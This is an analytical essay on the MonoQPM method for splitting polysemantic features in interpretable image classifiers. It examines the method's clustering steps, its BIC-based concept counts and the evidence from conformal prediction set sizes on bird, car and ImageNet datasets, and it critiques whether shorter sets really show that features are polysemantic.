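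Overlap between species' features matters more directly on photographs of species that do *not* use the feature. Suppose the feature responds to thick beaks and the picture shows a cardinal, which has a thick beak but is not one of the 20 species that use the feature. All 20 wrongly gain 2 points. If none of them shares any features with the cardinal, the gradient is only about 0.007, so training does little to make the feature ignore cardinals. But if one of them shares four of the cardinal's five features, the extra 2 points bring it level with the cardinal at 10 points, and the gradient is about 0.5.

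### One meaning among similar classes

If mistakes matter only among similar classes, a feature might have a consistent meaning within a group of similar classes and different meanings elsewhere. In the QPM paper, Norrenbrock and colleagues hypothesize that features are "locally monosemantic, while being globally polysemantic", meaning that among the classes close to a given class, a feature should respond to only one of its concepts. They measure the distance between two classes by the number of features the classes do not share, so the bronzed and shiny cowbirds are at a distance of one.

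Their evidence comes from the feature that separates the two cowbirds. CUB-2011 includes human annotations of visible attributes such as eye colour. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the feature's average value on photographs marked as showing a red eye, subtracted its average on the other photographs, and divided the result by the feature's overall mean, measured from its minimum. They did this first for the two cowbirds, then for larger and larger groups of species, up to the whole dataset. Between the cowbirds, the difference was almost four times the feature's mean. Across the dataset, the feature was much less sensitive to red eyes, which they attribute to its other meanings.

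The increase in loss from interference would produce this pattern. In our example, a clear photograph of a shiny cowbird gives that species a score of 10 and the bronzed cowbird a score of 8, which comes from the four shared features. If the red-eye feature also responded to glossy black wings, which both birds have, the bronzed cowbird would score 10 too, and the log loss would rise from 0.13 to 0.69. The gradient for the feature would be about 0.5, so training would strongly counteract this second meaning.

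Suppose the second concept appears only in a species that shares no features with the bronzed cowbird. On a photograph of that species, the bronzed cowbird's score rises from 0 to 2, and its contribution to the gradient is about 0.0003. The pressure against the second meaning is about 1,500 times weaker than with the shiny cowbird. If the distant species uses the feature itself, training favors the second meaning, because something about that species has to activate the feature.

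Norrenbrock and colleagues give essentially this explanation without the arithmetic. They say that when a feature activates for another of its concepts, the loss usually changes little, unless the activation adds to the score of a class that already scores highly. These exceptions are fairly easy to predict in a QPM, because classes that share many features tend to score highly on the same photographs.

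The red-eye example is weaker evidence than it first appears. Norrenbrock and colleagues call it anecdotal, and it concerns one feature in one model. It also compares only two cowbird species, and within that pair, having a red eye is nearly the same as being a bronzed cowbird. Almost any feature that separated the two species would therefore look like a red-eye detector. A feature that responded to neck shape, for example, could have scored about as well.

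The model's mistakes are more convincing evidence. In the example photographs of bronzed cowbirds, the QPM classified the bird correctly when its red eye was visible. When the eye was not visible, the QPM could confuse the bird with a shiny cowbird. This suggests that the feature depends on the eye, at least for this species.

Distant species that have red eyes but do not use the feature could also explain why the link with red eyes is weaker across the whole dataset. Training would tend to lower the feature on photographs of these species, which would weaken the link even if the feature had no second concept. Measuring the feature separately for red-eyed species that use it and those that do not would help to tell these explanations apart.

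If the hypothesis holds generally, the classes that share a feature should form groups of similar classes, with one concept for each group. The feature for white seabirds and sparrows mostly fits this pattern, but the parakeet auklet is an exception because both concepts appear within that one species. The hypothesis probably describes a tendency rather than a rule. The loss penalizes a second concept only where it would help a similar class, so a species can have both concepts if the classes similar to it don't use the feature.

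## How a mixed feature is split and its concepts counted

A trained network has no labels for the concepts a feature stands for, so Norrenbrock and colleagues infer them from the classes. They take the classes that share a feature, about 20 species for the birds, sort them into groups and treat each group as one concept. They do this with a simple baseline that compares the classes directly and with a more elaborate procedure, MonoQPM, that uses activity inside the network.

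### The clustering baseline

Norrenbrock and colleagues describe each class by its 2,048 weights in the last layer of the dense ResNet-50, one for each feature. For each feature of the QPM, they measure the straight-line distance between the descriptions of every pair of classes that share it. The descriptions of two gulls should be closer together than those of a gull and a sparrow.

They then build a tree of classes with Ward's method, a standard clustering method from 1963. Each class starts as its own cluster. Each step merges the two clusters whose merger least increases the total squared distance between the classes and their cluster centres. Suppose four classes each have one weight, with values 0, 1, 6 and 7. Merging the first two adds 0.5, as does merging the last two. Merging the two pairs adds 36, so it makes sense to stop before that step and keep two groups.

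Because the tree doesn't fix the number of groups, Norrenbrock and colleagues choose a total in advance, such as 100 concepts for 50 features, and repeatedly make the split that most reduces squared distance. Some features can therefore stay whole while others are split into three or more concepts.

Each total number of concepts is judged by *fuzziness*, which measures how long a classifier's lists of candidate classes must be to contain the true class at a chosen rate. Lower fuzziness is better. On the mixed dataset of birds and cars, fuzziness was clearly lowest at about two concepts per feature.

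This baseline puts each class in exactly one group, so a species can't have two of a feature's concepts. It also ignores what the feature responds to, so the distance between a gull and a sparrow is the same whether they share an eye feature or a plumage feature.

### What MonoQPM records

For each feature, MonoQPM uses the training photographs that show one of the feature's classes and that the QPM classifies correctly. A typical bird feature has about 600 such photographs.

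The next step is to record activity in the earlier layers. Each layer has many *channels*, and each channel produces a map of numbers over the picture. ResNet-50 applies a function called ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. MonoQPM records the share of positions in each map where the value is positive. If 49 of a map's 196 positions are positive, it records 0.25 for that channel. It doesn't record where the channel was active or how strongly.

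The idea comes from spline theory, which treats a ReLU network as a collection of simple functions, each covering one region of the possible inputs. The pattern of positive and zero values shows which region a picture falls in. Norrenbrock and colleagues hypothesise that a feature's different concepts lie in different regions. The share of positive positions is a crude summary of the pattern of positive and zero values, but they got similar results when they recorded average strength instead, so the summary probably loses little that is important.

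MonoQPM joins the records of all layers up to a certain depth. It leaves out the last layers because their activity increasingly reflects the final choice of class. To choose the depth, Norrenbrock and colleagues calculate the *participation ratio* of each layer:

PR = (Σ σᵢ)² / Σ σᵢ²

Each σᵢ is a singular value, which measures how much the photographs differ along one independent direction in the layer's record. The ratio estimates how many directions matter. Three equal singular values give a ratio of 3, while values of 10, 1 and 1 give about 1.4.

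Norrenbrock and colleagues find the layer with the highest ratio and then, among the layers before it, use the one with the highest ratio. They call this choice heuristic, but they compared it with fixed depths. Including the last 30% of the network raised the number of concepts and made the splits less useful.

### From many channels to one axis

The joined record is far too large to cluster reliably with 600 photographs, so MonoQPM first applies *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which the photographs vary most. The number of these directions it keeps is equal to the participation ratio at the chosen depth, rounded down.

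It then applies *linear discriminant analysis*, which uses the class labels. This technique finds the axis with the highest value of

(variance between the class averages) / (variance within the classes).

A good axis of this kind places photographs of the same species close together and different species far apart. With 20 species, the technique could produce up to 19 axes. MonoQPM keeps only the first, which reduces each photograph to a single number and makes the result easy to plot and quick to cluster. When Norrenbrock and colleagues kept more axes, they found many more concepts, but the log loss rose.

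### Choosing the number of concepts

MonoQPM now describes the photographs' positions on the axis as a *Gaussian mixture*, a sum of bell curves, each with its own centre, width and weight. It fits one curve, then two, and so on, with an upper limit of 30 or half the number of classes, whichever is smaller. No feature reached this limit.

More curves always allow a closer fit, so the procedure needs a penalty for adding them. It uses the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC):

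BIC(m) = (3m − 1) · ln(n) − 2 · ln(L)

Here m is the number of curves, n is the number of photographs, and L is the likelihood, which measures how well the curves fit. Each curve has three quantities to estimate, but the weights must add up to one, so the total is 3m − 1. MonoQPM chooses the m with the lowest BIC and takes it as the number of concepts.

Suppose a feature has 600 photographs, and the fitted log-likelihood, ln(L), is −850 with one curve, −780 with two and −775 with three. The BIC is then about 1,713, 1,592 and 1,601, so MonoQPM would choose two concepts. The third curve raises the log-likelihood by only 5, and with 600 photographs an extra curve has to raise it by about 9.6 to lower the BIC.

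The Akaike criterion, a common alternative, has a penalty that doesn't grow with the number of photographs. An extra curve only has to raise the log-likelihood by 3, so the same data would give three concepts.

A good statistical reason to prefer BIC is that, with enough data, it identifies the true model, which the Akaike criterion does not guarantee. *Classes of low-frequency earthquakes based on inter-time distribution reveal a precursor event*, which fits the same kind of mixture to earthquake data, uses BIC for this property, called consistency. But consistency assumes that one of the candidate models is true. *3D morphology-based clustering and simulation of human pyramidal cell dendritic spines*, a study of nerve cells, notes that Gaussian mixtures with enough components can approximate any distribution. A single lopsided group could therefore need two bell curves, and BIC would count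 it as two concepts.

This may have happened in one feature from the mixed dataset. BIC gave it three concepts, but two of them had the same classes. Norrenbrock and colleagues point out that the feature is effectively split only once, and that the number of concepts is therefore a limited measure on its own.

### Seabirds, sparrows and an auklet

In the final step, MonoQPM assigns classes to concepts. For every photograph, the fitted curves give a probability of belonging to each concept. MonoQPM averages these probabilities over the photographs of a class and assigns the class to every concept whose average is at least

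τ = 1 / (2 × number of concepts).

With two concepts, the threshold is 0.25. It can't be higher than 0.5, since a class divided evenly between the two concepts might then have neither. Norrenbrock and colleagues chose half that maximum because it worked well in their tests, although every value they tried improved on the original QPM.

In the feature for white seabirds and sparrows, the glaucous-winged gull belongs only to the seabird concept, and the sparrows belong only to the sparrow concept. The parakeet auklet averages 0.66 for seabirds and 0.34 for sparrows, so it belongs to both. With a threshold of 0.5, it would belong only to the seabird concept.

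It's unclear what the 0.34 means, because different arrangements of the photographs could give the same average. A third of the auklet photographs could lie among the sparrows, perhaps because the feature responds to something different in them. Or most of the photographs could lie between the two clusters, because the auklet doesn't closely resemble either group.

### How many concepts per feature

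With a ResNet-50 and the standard limits, MonoQPM finds an average of 2.58 concepts per feature on CUB-2011, 2.38 on Stanford Cars and 4.93 on ImageNet. On the mixed dataset of birds and cars, the average is 2.64.

The higher figure for ImageNet is unsurprising, since each feature covers about 100 classes there. After splitting, a concept still covers at least 20 ImageNet classes on average, about as many as an unsplit feature covers on the bird dataset.

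The ImageNet count could also be higher partly because the dataset is larger, and not because its features mix more concepts. A typical ImageNet feature has up to 128,000 photographs. With that many, another curve meets the BIC threshold if it improves the log-likelihood by about 0.00014 per photograph, compared with 0.016 on CUB-2011. Small departures from a bell shape that would not justify another curve on CUB-2011 could therefore count as separate concepts on ImageNet.

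The counts also vary between networks. A ResNet-34 has 2.41 concepts per feature on the birds and 2.07 on the cars. Inception-v3, another standard image classifier, has more on the cars (4.05) than on the birds (3.58).

Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested changes to individual parts of the procedure on the same trained ResNet-50 QPMs. Some variations replaced the bell curves with k-means, a simpler clustering method, or replaced BIC with another rule. Others replaced the record of internal activity with a description from DINOv3, a large vision model. In the masked versions, DINOv3 received only the parts of the picture where the feature was active.

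| Variation | Concepts per feature, CUB-2011 | Concepts per feature, Stanford Cars | Fuzziness, CUB-2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 1 | 1 | 2.75 |
| k-means | 2.36 | 2.13 | 1.99 |
| Standard MonoQPM | 2.58 | 2.38 | 1.97 |
| Average strength of each channel | 2.76 | 2.62 | 1.94 |
| Akaike criterion | 3.37 | 3.23 | 1.96 |
| DINOv3, masked picture | 4.18 | 5.08 | 2.02 |
| DINOv3, masked picture with a wider mask | 4.26 | 5.50 | 1.98 |
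| DINOv3, whole picture | 6.93 | 8.07 | 3.39 |

The fuzziness figures come from the version of the measure that is more sensitive to stray score on unlikely classes. All the splits except the one in the last row are about equally useful, but their concept counts range from 2.36 to 4.26 on CUB-2011, and on Stanford Cars the largest count is more than twice the smallest.

Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that the successful variations agree on the features whose mixing has the most effect and disagree on divisions that hardly matter. That seems plausible, and it would mean we can't judge from usefulness whether a feature has two concepts or four. The finding that an average feature divides into more than one group is much more robust than any particular count.

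### Two kinds of bird or two reasons to respond

A more basic doubt is what the groups represent. Norrenbrock and colleagues concede that the feature for white water birds and flycatcher-like birds could be responding to the eye in all of them.

The two clusters in the internal activations could well appear even if the feature responded only to eyes, because MonoQPM records activations from the whole image. Water birds and flycatchers differ in shape, colour and background, and the earlier layers respond to all of these.

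An invented example shows the problem. Three earlier channels respond to an eye, a white wing and a streaked back, respectively. One feature is the eye channel's value, and another is the sum of the wing and back channels. The table gives each channel's activity, then its contribution to each feature.

| Picture | Activity | Contributions to the eye feature | Contributions to the mixed feature |
|---|---|---|---|
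| Gull | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) |
| Sparrow | (3, 0, 3) | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |

Both features have a value of 3 on both pictures. Clustering the activity would split both features, because the gull and the sparrow differ in activity, but clustering the contributions would split only the mixed feature.

MonoQPM clusters a summary of the activity. It uses only the list of classes assigned to the feature and the photographs of those classes, and does not use the feature's value directly. If two features were assigned the same 20 species, MonoQPM would split them identically, even if one responded to eyes and the other to plumage.

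The discriminant axis makes this worse, because it is the direction that best separates the species. If seabirds and sparrows share a feature, the largest difference among its species will probably be between those two groups, whatever the feature responds to.

Discriminant analysis can even separate groups that don't differ. *Thirty years of geometric morphometrics*, a review of methods for comparing biological shapes, warns that it "always separates groups" unless there are far more cases than variables. The review gives an example in which 100 women are divided into two arbitrary groups. When the measurements were first reduced to four principal components, however, discriminant analysis separated the groups about as much as a method less prone to the problem. MonoQPM includes a similar reduction, so false separation seems less of a worry than real differences between species that have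 nothing to do with the feature.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, clustered contributions instead. They estimated how much each channel in the layer below contributed to a neuron by multiplying the channel's activity by the neuron's sensitivity to it. For each neuron in networks trained on ImageNet, they used these contributions to group the 100 pictures that activated it most strongly. They then cropped the pictures to the part relevant to the neuron and used CLIP, a separate vision model, to measure how similar the crops within each group were.

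Clustering contributions produced more coherent groups than clustering activity. One neuron, for example, responded to vegetation on the horizon, but the activity also varied with unrelated objects such as boats and aeroplanes. This is fairly direct evidence that whole-picture activity can be misleading about a single neuron. However, it doesn't test MonoQPM, which uses several earlier layers and a discriminant axis, and CLIP's measure of similarity may differ from the network's.

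*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) also clusters contributions, but at single locations in the picture instead of over the whole picture. Its clustering method finds the number of groups from the data and can leave ambiguous cases out. It needs no class labels, so nothing in it favours a division by species. Applying such a method to a QPM's features would address most of the doubt. Another test would be to hide the eye in photographs of both the water birds and the flycatchers. If the feature's value fell sharply in both groups, the feature would probably stand for one concept.

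### The evidence for real mixtures

MonoQPM doesn't split some bird and car features, so the discriminant axis doesn't always create clusters. But a feature used only for similar-looking species should stay unsplit whether MonoQPM detects reasons for responding or kinds of bird. A feature that is used for very different birds and still forms a single cluster would help distinguish these two possibilities.

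When MonoQPM splits a feature, the BIC difference between fitting one curve and fitting two is typically about 100, far above the 10 that Norrenbrock and colleagues cite as the conventional threshold for very strong evidence. With 600 photographs, a difference of 100 means an average gain in log-likelihood of about 0.1 per photograph.

I find this less impressive than it sounds. BIC treats the photographs as 600 independent observations, but they come in about 20 sets of similar pictures, and the axis was chosen to make each set compact. Both facts make large BIC differences easier to reach. Even if the two clusters of photographs are real, we still don't know whether the feature responds to them for different reasons.

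The case is stronger for birds and cars. They have so little in common that we already have good reason to expect any feature they share to be a mixture. MonoQPM separated the two perfectly in every such feature, without information about which dataset a class came from. A record of the whole picture would probably separate them in any feature, so this result alone doesn't show that the features are mixed, but it does show that MonoQPM can find a division that should exist.

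Splitting also improves predictions, which Norrenbrock and colleagues treat as their main evidence. But the clustering baseline, which uses no information about why a feature responds, improves them almost as much. At two concepts per feature, it reduces fuzziness on CUB-2011 from 2.75 to 2.00, compared with 1.97 for MonoQPM. On Stanford Cars it does better than MonoQPM, at 1.39 against 1.47.

This makes sense because the split model treats a concept as present when the highest-scoring class that uses the feature has that concept, and it removes the feature's contribution from classes without it. Any grouping that keeps similar classes together will therefore tend to lower the scores of unlikely classes, which would help even if the feature responded to an eye in every class that uses it.

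However, splits based on DINOv3's description of the whole picture made fuzziness worse than no splitting. MonoQPM also avoided the increase in log loss that the baseline caused on CUB-2011, so its groups seem better in some respects. Splitting each feature into random groups of the same sizes would be a useful control, but Norrenbrock and colleagues don't report one. Comparing MonoQPM with groups based on contributions would be even more informative.

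### Concepts without names

These problems would be easier to settle if we could name what each feature responds to. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) takes this approach with language models, giving each feature several descriptions in words. Norrenbrock and colleagues object that words can miss distinctions that matter to the network, as with black and brown.

A single concept can also look like a mixture because of the words used to describe it. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) clusters the activity produced by a neuron's most activating images. One neuron in the paper responds to elliptical shapes in many categories of object. It would seem polysemantic to someone who looked only at the categories, but its images form a single cluster. Other features may respond to a common property that, unlike this one, has no name.

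MonoQPM has the advantage of finding groups without naming them, but it can't reliably distinguish an unfamiliar concept from a mixture. If birds that otherwise look very different share a single unnamed property, the whole-picture record may split them into separate groups.

A feature can also have several groups without standing for several *unrelated* concepts. *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models* describes a method that finds finer sub-concepts within the concepts a model has already learned. Similarly, a feature for white plumage might split into white wings and white bellies. MonoQPM would count two concepts, but most people would say the feature has one fairly broad meaning.

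Some concepts may not have natural boundaries. One neuron in the concept-vectors study separated into such fine distinctions that the researchers suggested viewing concepts as varying continuously. A feature that responded to everything from pale grey to white would then have no correct number of concepts. The number counted would depend on the amount of data and the penalty for adding another curve.

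## What splitting changes in the predictions

Splitting never changes which class a QPM ranks first, so a MonoQPM is exactly as accurate as the QPM it came from. Only the scores of the other classes change, so any improvement in the predictions has to come from those scores.

### How the split model computes its scores

The network and its 50 feature values stay as they were. For each photograph, the split model first calculates the ordinary logits, then uses them to decide which concept of each feature is present:

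g(c) = f(d), if the highest-scoring class that uses feature d has concept c

g(c) = μ(d), otherwise

Here f(d) is the feature's value, g(c) is the new value for concept c, and μ(d) is the feature's value when it is off. Each class then adds up its five features again, but from each feature it can only draw on the concepts it has:

new logit of class y = Σ max g(c), over the concepts c of feature d that y has

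where the sum runs over the features d of class y.

In the invented example, 12 water birds and 8 finches share a feature, and each active feature adds 2 points to a species' score while an inactive one adds 0. On a clear photograph of a gull, the gull scores 10, and the species that share only this feature with it score 2. Because the gull scores highest of the 20 species, splitting the feature counts white plumage as present and a thick beak as absent. The other water birds keep their 2 points, and the finches drop to 0. A species with both concepts would keep its points whichever one counted as present.

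The gull remains the top prediction. It has the highest logit of all 200 species, so it also has the highest logit among the species that use each of its features. Its concepts therefore always count as present, and it keeps all 10 points. The other species keep their points or lose some, as long as no feature falls below its "off" value.

The rule does harm when the first choice is wrong. Suppose the picture shows a finch, but the QPM gives the gull 8 points and the finch 6, of which 2 come from the shared feature. The rule treats the finch's concept as absent, so the finch drops to 4 points. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of the true class falls from 0.12 to 0.02 and the log loss rises from 2.13 to 4.02. If the picture had shown a gull, the same change would have lowered the loss from 0.13 to 0.02. One such mistake therefore cancels the gain from about 17 pictures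 classified correctly with these scores.

The log loss on CUB-2011 was 0.69 both before and after the split. On the 85% of test photographs that the QPM classifies correctly, splitting can only lower the loss or leave it unchanged, so any improvement there must have been offset by a higher loss on the other 15%. The unchanged average shows only that removing interference in this way brings no net improvement on test photographs, not that interference is harmless.

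The loss on the training photographs would be more informative. The network presumably classifies most of them correctly, so splitting should lower this loss. The size of the drop would indicate how much separate features could have reduced the loss during training, at least for these groupings.

The order of the most likely classes hardly changes either. Top-5 accuracy is the share of photographs whose true class is among the five highest-scoring classes, and top-2, top-10 and top-20 accuracy are defined the same way. With a ResNet-50, these figures changed by between −0.07 and +0.16 percentage points across four datasets. The largest gain, in top-10 accuracy on CUB-2011, amounts to about nine photographs. The clustering baseline had a larger effect, lowering top-10 accuracy on ImageNet by 0.59 points with three concepts per feature.

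### How prediction sets work

A birdwatcher might prefer a short list of candidates to a single guess, provided that the list usually contains the right species. *Conformal prediction* is a standard way to build such prediction sets from the output of any classifier. It has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled photographs that played no part in training, called the calibration set.
2. For each one, calculate a misfit score that says how poorly the true class fits the picture, according to the classifier.
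3. Find the threshold that, say, 90% of these scores do not exceed.
4. For a new photograph, list every class whose misfit score is no higher than the threshold.

Norrenbrock and colleagues set aside ten test photographs per class for calibration, or 2,000 for the birds. With a permitted error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 1,801st lowest of the 2,000 scores. If the new photographs come from the same source as the calibration set, at least 90% of the prediction sets should contain the true class. The share that do is called the *coverage*.

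The guarantee holds on average, not for each species. A classifier could cover easy species 99% of the time and difficult ones 60% of the time and still reach 90% overall.

The MonoQPM paper uses two misfit scores. The threshold score, THR, is the negative of the class's probability, so the set contains every class whose probability is above a fixed value. The cumulative score, APS (for "adaptive prediction sets"), adds the class's probability to the probabilities of all classes ranked above it. The set starts with the most likely class and continues down the ranking while the running total stays within the threshold. APS is meant to make coverage more even between easy and difficult photographs, and its sets are usually larger than those from THR.

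The score given to unlikely classes affects the two methods very differently. In the next invented example, a photograph shows a gull, one similar gull species is a plausible alternative, and 20 unrelated species have nearly equal, very small probabilities. In the first column, a mixed feature adds 2 points to the score of each of the 20 unrelated species, and in the second, splitting has removed those points.

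| | With the extra score | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true gull | 0.854 | 0.920 |
| Probability of the similar gull | 0.063 | 0.068 |
| Probability of each unrelated species | 0.0041 | 0.0006 |
| Log loss | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Species in the THR set (probability of at least 0.05) | 2 | 2 |
| Species in the APS set (running total of at most 0.99) | 19 | 5 |

The THR set stays the same because both gulls are above the cut-off in either case and the unrelated species are far below it. The APS set shrinks because the two gulls now account for 0.988 of the probability instead of 0.918, so the unrelated species have to make up much less of the required total.

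The example keeps the thresholds fixed, whereas a real test recalibrates them after the split. If the extra score followed the same pattern in every photograph, the new threshold would largely cancel its effect, because the ranking of the classes would stay much the same. But the same threshold applies to every photograph, so extra score that varies between photographs can still enlarge the sets.

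Set length depends on the permitted error rate, so it helps to have a measure that covers all error rates at once. *Fuzziness* starts from a number for each wrong class, its p-value:

p = (number of calibration scores at least as high as the misfit score of the class + 1) / (number of calibration scores + 1)

If 99 of the 2,000 calibration scores are at least as high as a wrong species' score, that species has a p-value of 100/2,001, or about 0.05. It appears in the set whenever the permitted error rate is below about 5%. Fuzziness is the sum of the wrong classes' p-values, averaged over the test photographs.

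This sum, the fuzziness, is the average number of wrong classes in the set when every error rate counts equally, because a class with a p-value of 0.05 is in the set for 5% of the possible error rates.

### Before and after the split

The table gives the results at the standard limits of 50 features and five per class. CUBCars is the mixed dataset of birds and cars. Swin-tiny is a small transformer, a different type of network from the other three.

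| Network | Dataset | APS fuzziness | THR fuzziness | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CUB-2011 | 2.75 → 1.97 | 1.18 → 1.03 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Stanford Cars | 1.92 → 1.47 | 0.75 → 0.69 | 0.40 → 0.40 |
| ResNet-50 | CUBCars | 3.82 → 2.69 | 1.31 → 1.18 | 0.55 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20.46 → 16.45 | 9.73 → 9.33 | 1.35 → 1.36 |
| ResNet-34 | CUB-2011 | 3.06 → 2.25 | 1.50 → 1.34 | 0.79 → 0.80 |
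| ResNet-34 | Stanford Cars | 2.57 → 1.91 | 1.15 → 1.08 | 0.48 → 0.48 |
| ResNet-34 | CUBCars | 5.16 → 3.53 | 2.04 → 1.87 | 0.67 → 0.67 |
| Inception-v3 | CUB-2011 | 3.81 → 3.28 | 1.97 → 1.88 | 0.85 → 0.89 |
| Inception-v3 | Stanford Cars | 2.37 → 2.07 | 1.50 → 1.53 | 0.50 → 0.52 |
| Inception-v3 | CUBCars | 4.79 → 3.94 | 3.00 → 2.87 | 0.72 → 0.72 |
| Swin-tiny | CUB-2011 | 1.56 → 1.38 | 1.33 → 1.36 | 0.81 → 0.87 |

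APS fuzziness fell in every case, by 20% to 30% with a ResNet-50. THR fuzziness fell in nine of eleven cases, by 4% to 13% with a ResNet-50. This is roughly what we would expect from the gull example if much of the removed score was on unlikely classes.

Shorter sets are an improvement only if they don't miss the true class more often. Norrenbrock and colleagues found that the gap between target and actual coverage stayed small, growing slightly on some datasets and shrinking on others.

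They also report that, at 88% coverage on ImageNet, APS sets after the split are 66% as long as before. This is a large improvement, but it applies to only one coverage level. Fuzziness, which takes all coverage levels into account, fell only to 80% of its former value. The usual coverage levels are 90% and 95%, so 88% may be a favourable level at which to measure.

The MonoQPM's APS sets were smaller than the dense model's on the birds (1.97 against 2.05) and on CUBCars (2.69 against 3.05), and about equal on the cars. Norrenbrock and colleagues present this as an interpretable model outperforming a black box, which is true of APS fuzziness on these datasets, but the dense model was still far better on THR fuzziness (0.65 against 1.03 on the birds) and on log loss. On ImageNet, the MonoQPM's APS fuzziness was 5.49, so splitting closed only about a quarter of the gap between the QPM and the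 dense model.

The results for Swin-tiny are weaker. THR fuzziness and log loss both rose, and only APS fuzziness improved. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that this is because Swin-tiny does not use ReLU, whose zeros their method relies on. That may be part of the reason, but they also tried recording the average strength of each channel, which does not need ReLU, and THR fuzziness was even higher, at 1.42. Every splitting method they tried on Swin-tiny raised both THR fuzziness and log loss.

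Another possible reason is that splitting had less to improve in the Swin-tiny QPM, whose APS fuzziness was already 1.56 before splitting, far below the ResNet-50's 2.75. If its unlikely classes already received little false score, removing that score would help little, while the harm on misclassified photographs would remain.

After the split, Inception-v3's log loss on the birds rose from 0.85 to 0.89, but its top-5 accuracy improved by 0.61 points. The split probably lowered the true class's score on some misclassified photographs, which raised the log loss, but lowered the scores of some wrong classes even more, which moved the true class up the ranking.

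### Separating birds from cars

Predictions can improve even when the groups are wrong. CUBCars offers a more direct check, because a feature that both birds and cars use has a known division. The dataset has 396 classes, so an average of about 40 classes use each feature.

Norrenbrock and colleagues measured how closely the concepts follow this division. For each concept, they took all pairs of classes that have it and calculated the share in which both classes come from the same dataset, then averaged over the concepts. If an unsplit feature served 20 birds and 20 cars, 380 of its 780 pairs would match, a share of 0.49. A group that contains only birds or only cars has a share of 1.

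The average for the unsplit ResNet-50 QPM was 0.62, so its features leaned towards one dataset but were often mixed. After MonoQPM, the average was 1.00, so every concept contained classes from only one dataset. The average was also 1.00 for ResNet-34 and Inception-v3. The clustering baseline, at two concepts per feature, reached 0.93, 0.80 and 0.85 for the three networks.

The baseline's errors show that the task was not trivial. The cleaner groups seem to have helped predictions in some networks. With ResNet-34, MonoQPM reduced APS fuzziness from 5.16 to 3.53, while the baseline reduced it only to 4.05. But with ResNet-50, APS fuzziness was almost the same for the two methods (2.69 and 2.71), and the baseline was slightly better on THR fuzziness (1.15 against 1.18).

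The birds alone have no such known division. Norrenbrock and colleagues instead compared the classes within each concept using the 312 visible attributes that people annotated in CUB-2011. The average similarity rose from 0.64 to 0.70 after the split. The baseline also reached 0.70, as expected of a method that groups similar classes. The rise shows that classes within the new groups are more alike than those within the old ones. This would also be true if each original feature had responded to a single concept and the split had merely sorted its species by appearance.

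### Would a feature with one concept give the same result?

MonoQPM may split a feature into a gull group and a sparrow group even if the feature responds to an eye in both. The formulas at the start of this section use only the feature values, the logits and the table of groups, so if those were the same, the prediction sets would shrink as much as they would for a feature that does stand for several concepts.

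Sets can therefore be shorter even when the feature stands for a single concept. Shorter sets show that the division into groups helped prediction, but they don't establish that the feature was polysemantic.

Norrenbrock and colleagues would probably accept part of this, since they propose measuring polysemanticity by usefulness for prediction. But under that measure, a feature can count as polysemantic because its classes fall into useful groups, even if it responds to the same thing in all of them.

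The choice between these readings depends on whether splitting has any effect that a general preference for classes similar to the first choice would not have. Several results are relevant to this question.

**Sharper probabilities.** Dividing all logits by a constant, called the temperature, keeps the classes in the same order but makes their probabilities more even if the constant is above 1 and less even if it is below 1. Dabah and Tirer (2024) found in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* that this alone can greatly change the size of APS sets. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes, dividing the logits by 1.52 made the stated confidence more accurate but increased the average size of APS sets at 90% coverage from 5.31 classes to 9.14. The average size of THR sets hardly changed, from 1.62 to 1.57.

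In the opposite direction, that change shortens APS sets by 42%, and it has nothing to do with concepts. But on the 5% of classes with the worst coverage, the gap between actual and target coverage was 12.6 points with the shorter sets and 9.0 with the longer ones. It would be worth checking whether MonoQPM's shorter sets have the same drawback, since an average over all test photographs can't show it.

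Norrenbrock and colleagues anticipated the first problem. They divided the logits of a bird QPM by a range of temperatures and found that APS and THR fuzziness moved in opposite directions. MonoQPM improved both, so its effect is more than a uniform sharpening of the probabilities. This is a good control for uniform sharpening, but splitting lowers the scores of some classes and not those of the classes most like the first choice.

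**Class similarity.** Fargion, Dabah and Tirer (2025) tested that preference in ordinary dense networks without split features. In *Enhancing Conformal Prediction via Class Similarity*, they added a fixed penalty to the misfit score of every class outside the group containing the network's first choice, and chose the size of the penalty using part of the calibration data. In CIFAR-100, the groups are 20 sets of five related classes, such as beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale.

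With the human groups, the average THR set of a ResNet-50 at 95% coverage fell from 3.68 classes to 3.17. The average set also fell, from 3.83 to 3.50, with RAPS, a relative of APS that already penalises long sets. When Fargion and colleagues replaced the human groups with similarities between the network's own average features for each class, the sets shrank further, to 2.92 for THR and 3.17 for RAPS.

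They also proved that a small penalty shortens the average set under a condition that is, roughly,

(probability that the true class is outside the group) × (classes inside) < (probability that it is inside) × (classes outside).

For CIFAR-100, five classes are inside the group and 95 are outside. Even if the true class were outside half the time, the left side of the condition would be 2.5 and the right side 47.5. The condition does not depend on what individual features respond to, so most reasonably accurate classifiers should produce shorter sets.

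The comparison with MonoQPM is imperfect because Fargion and colleagues changed the misfit scores directly, while MonoQPM changes the logits, and only for classes that share a feature. But both methods favour classes similar to the first choice, and their improvements are similar in size.

In the CHiQPM paper, the Hannover group had already used a related idea without splitting anything. They build prediction sets from the classes that share the most active features with the first choice, and describe these sets as competitive in length with those of THR and APS.

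If any division shortened the sets, the quality of MonoQPM's groups would not matter. MonoQPM has no control with random groups, but Fargion and colleagues tried random similarities between classes. The table shows the average set length for CIFAR-100 at 90% coverage.

| Penalty | THR, ResNet-50 | THR, ResNet-34 | RAPS, ResNet-50 | RAPS, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.62 | 1.75 | 2.70 | 4.33 |
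| On classes outside the human group | 1.54 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 2.60 |
| By the network's own class similarity | 1.53 | 1.65 | 1.89 | 2.18 |
| By random similarity | 1.65 | 1.70 | 2.29 | 2.99 |
| Equal for all classes but the first choice | 1.67 | 1.74 | 2.19 | 2.82 |

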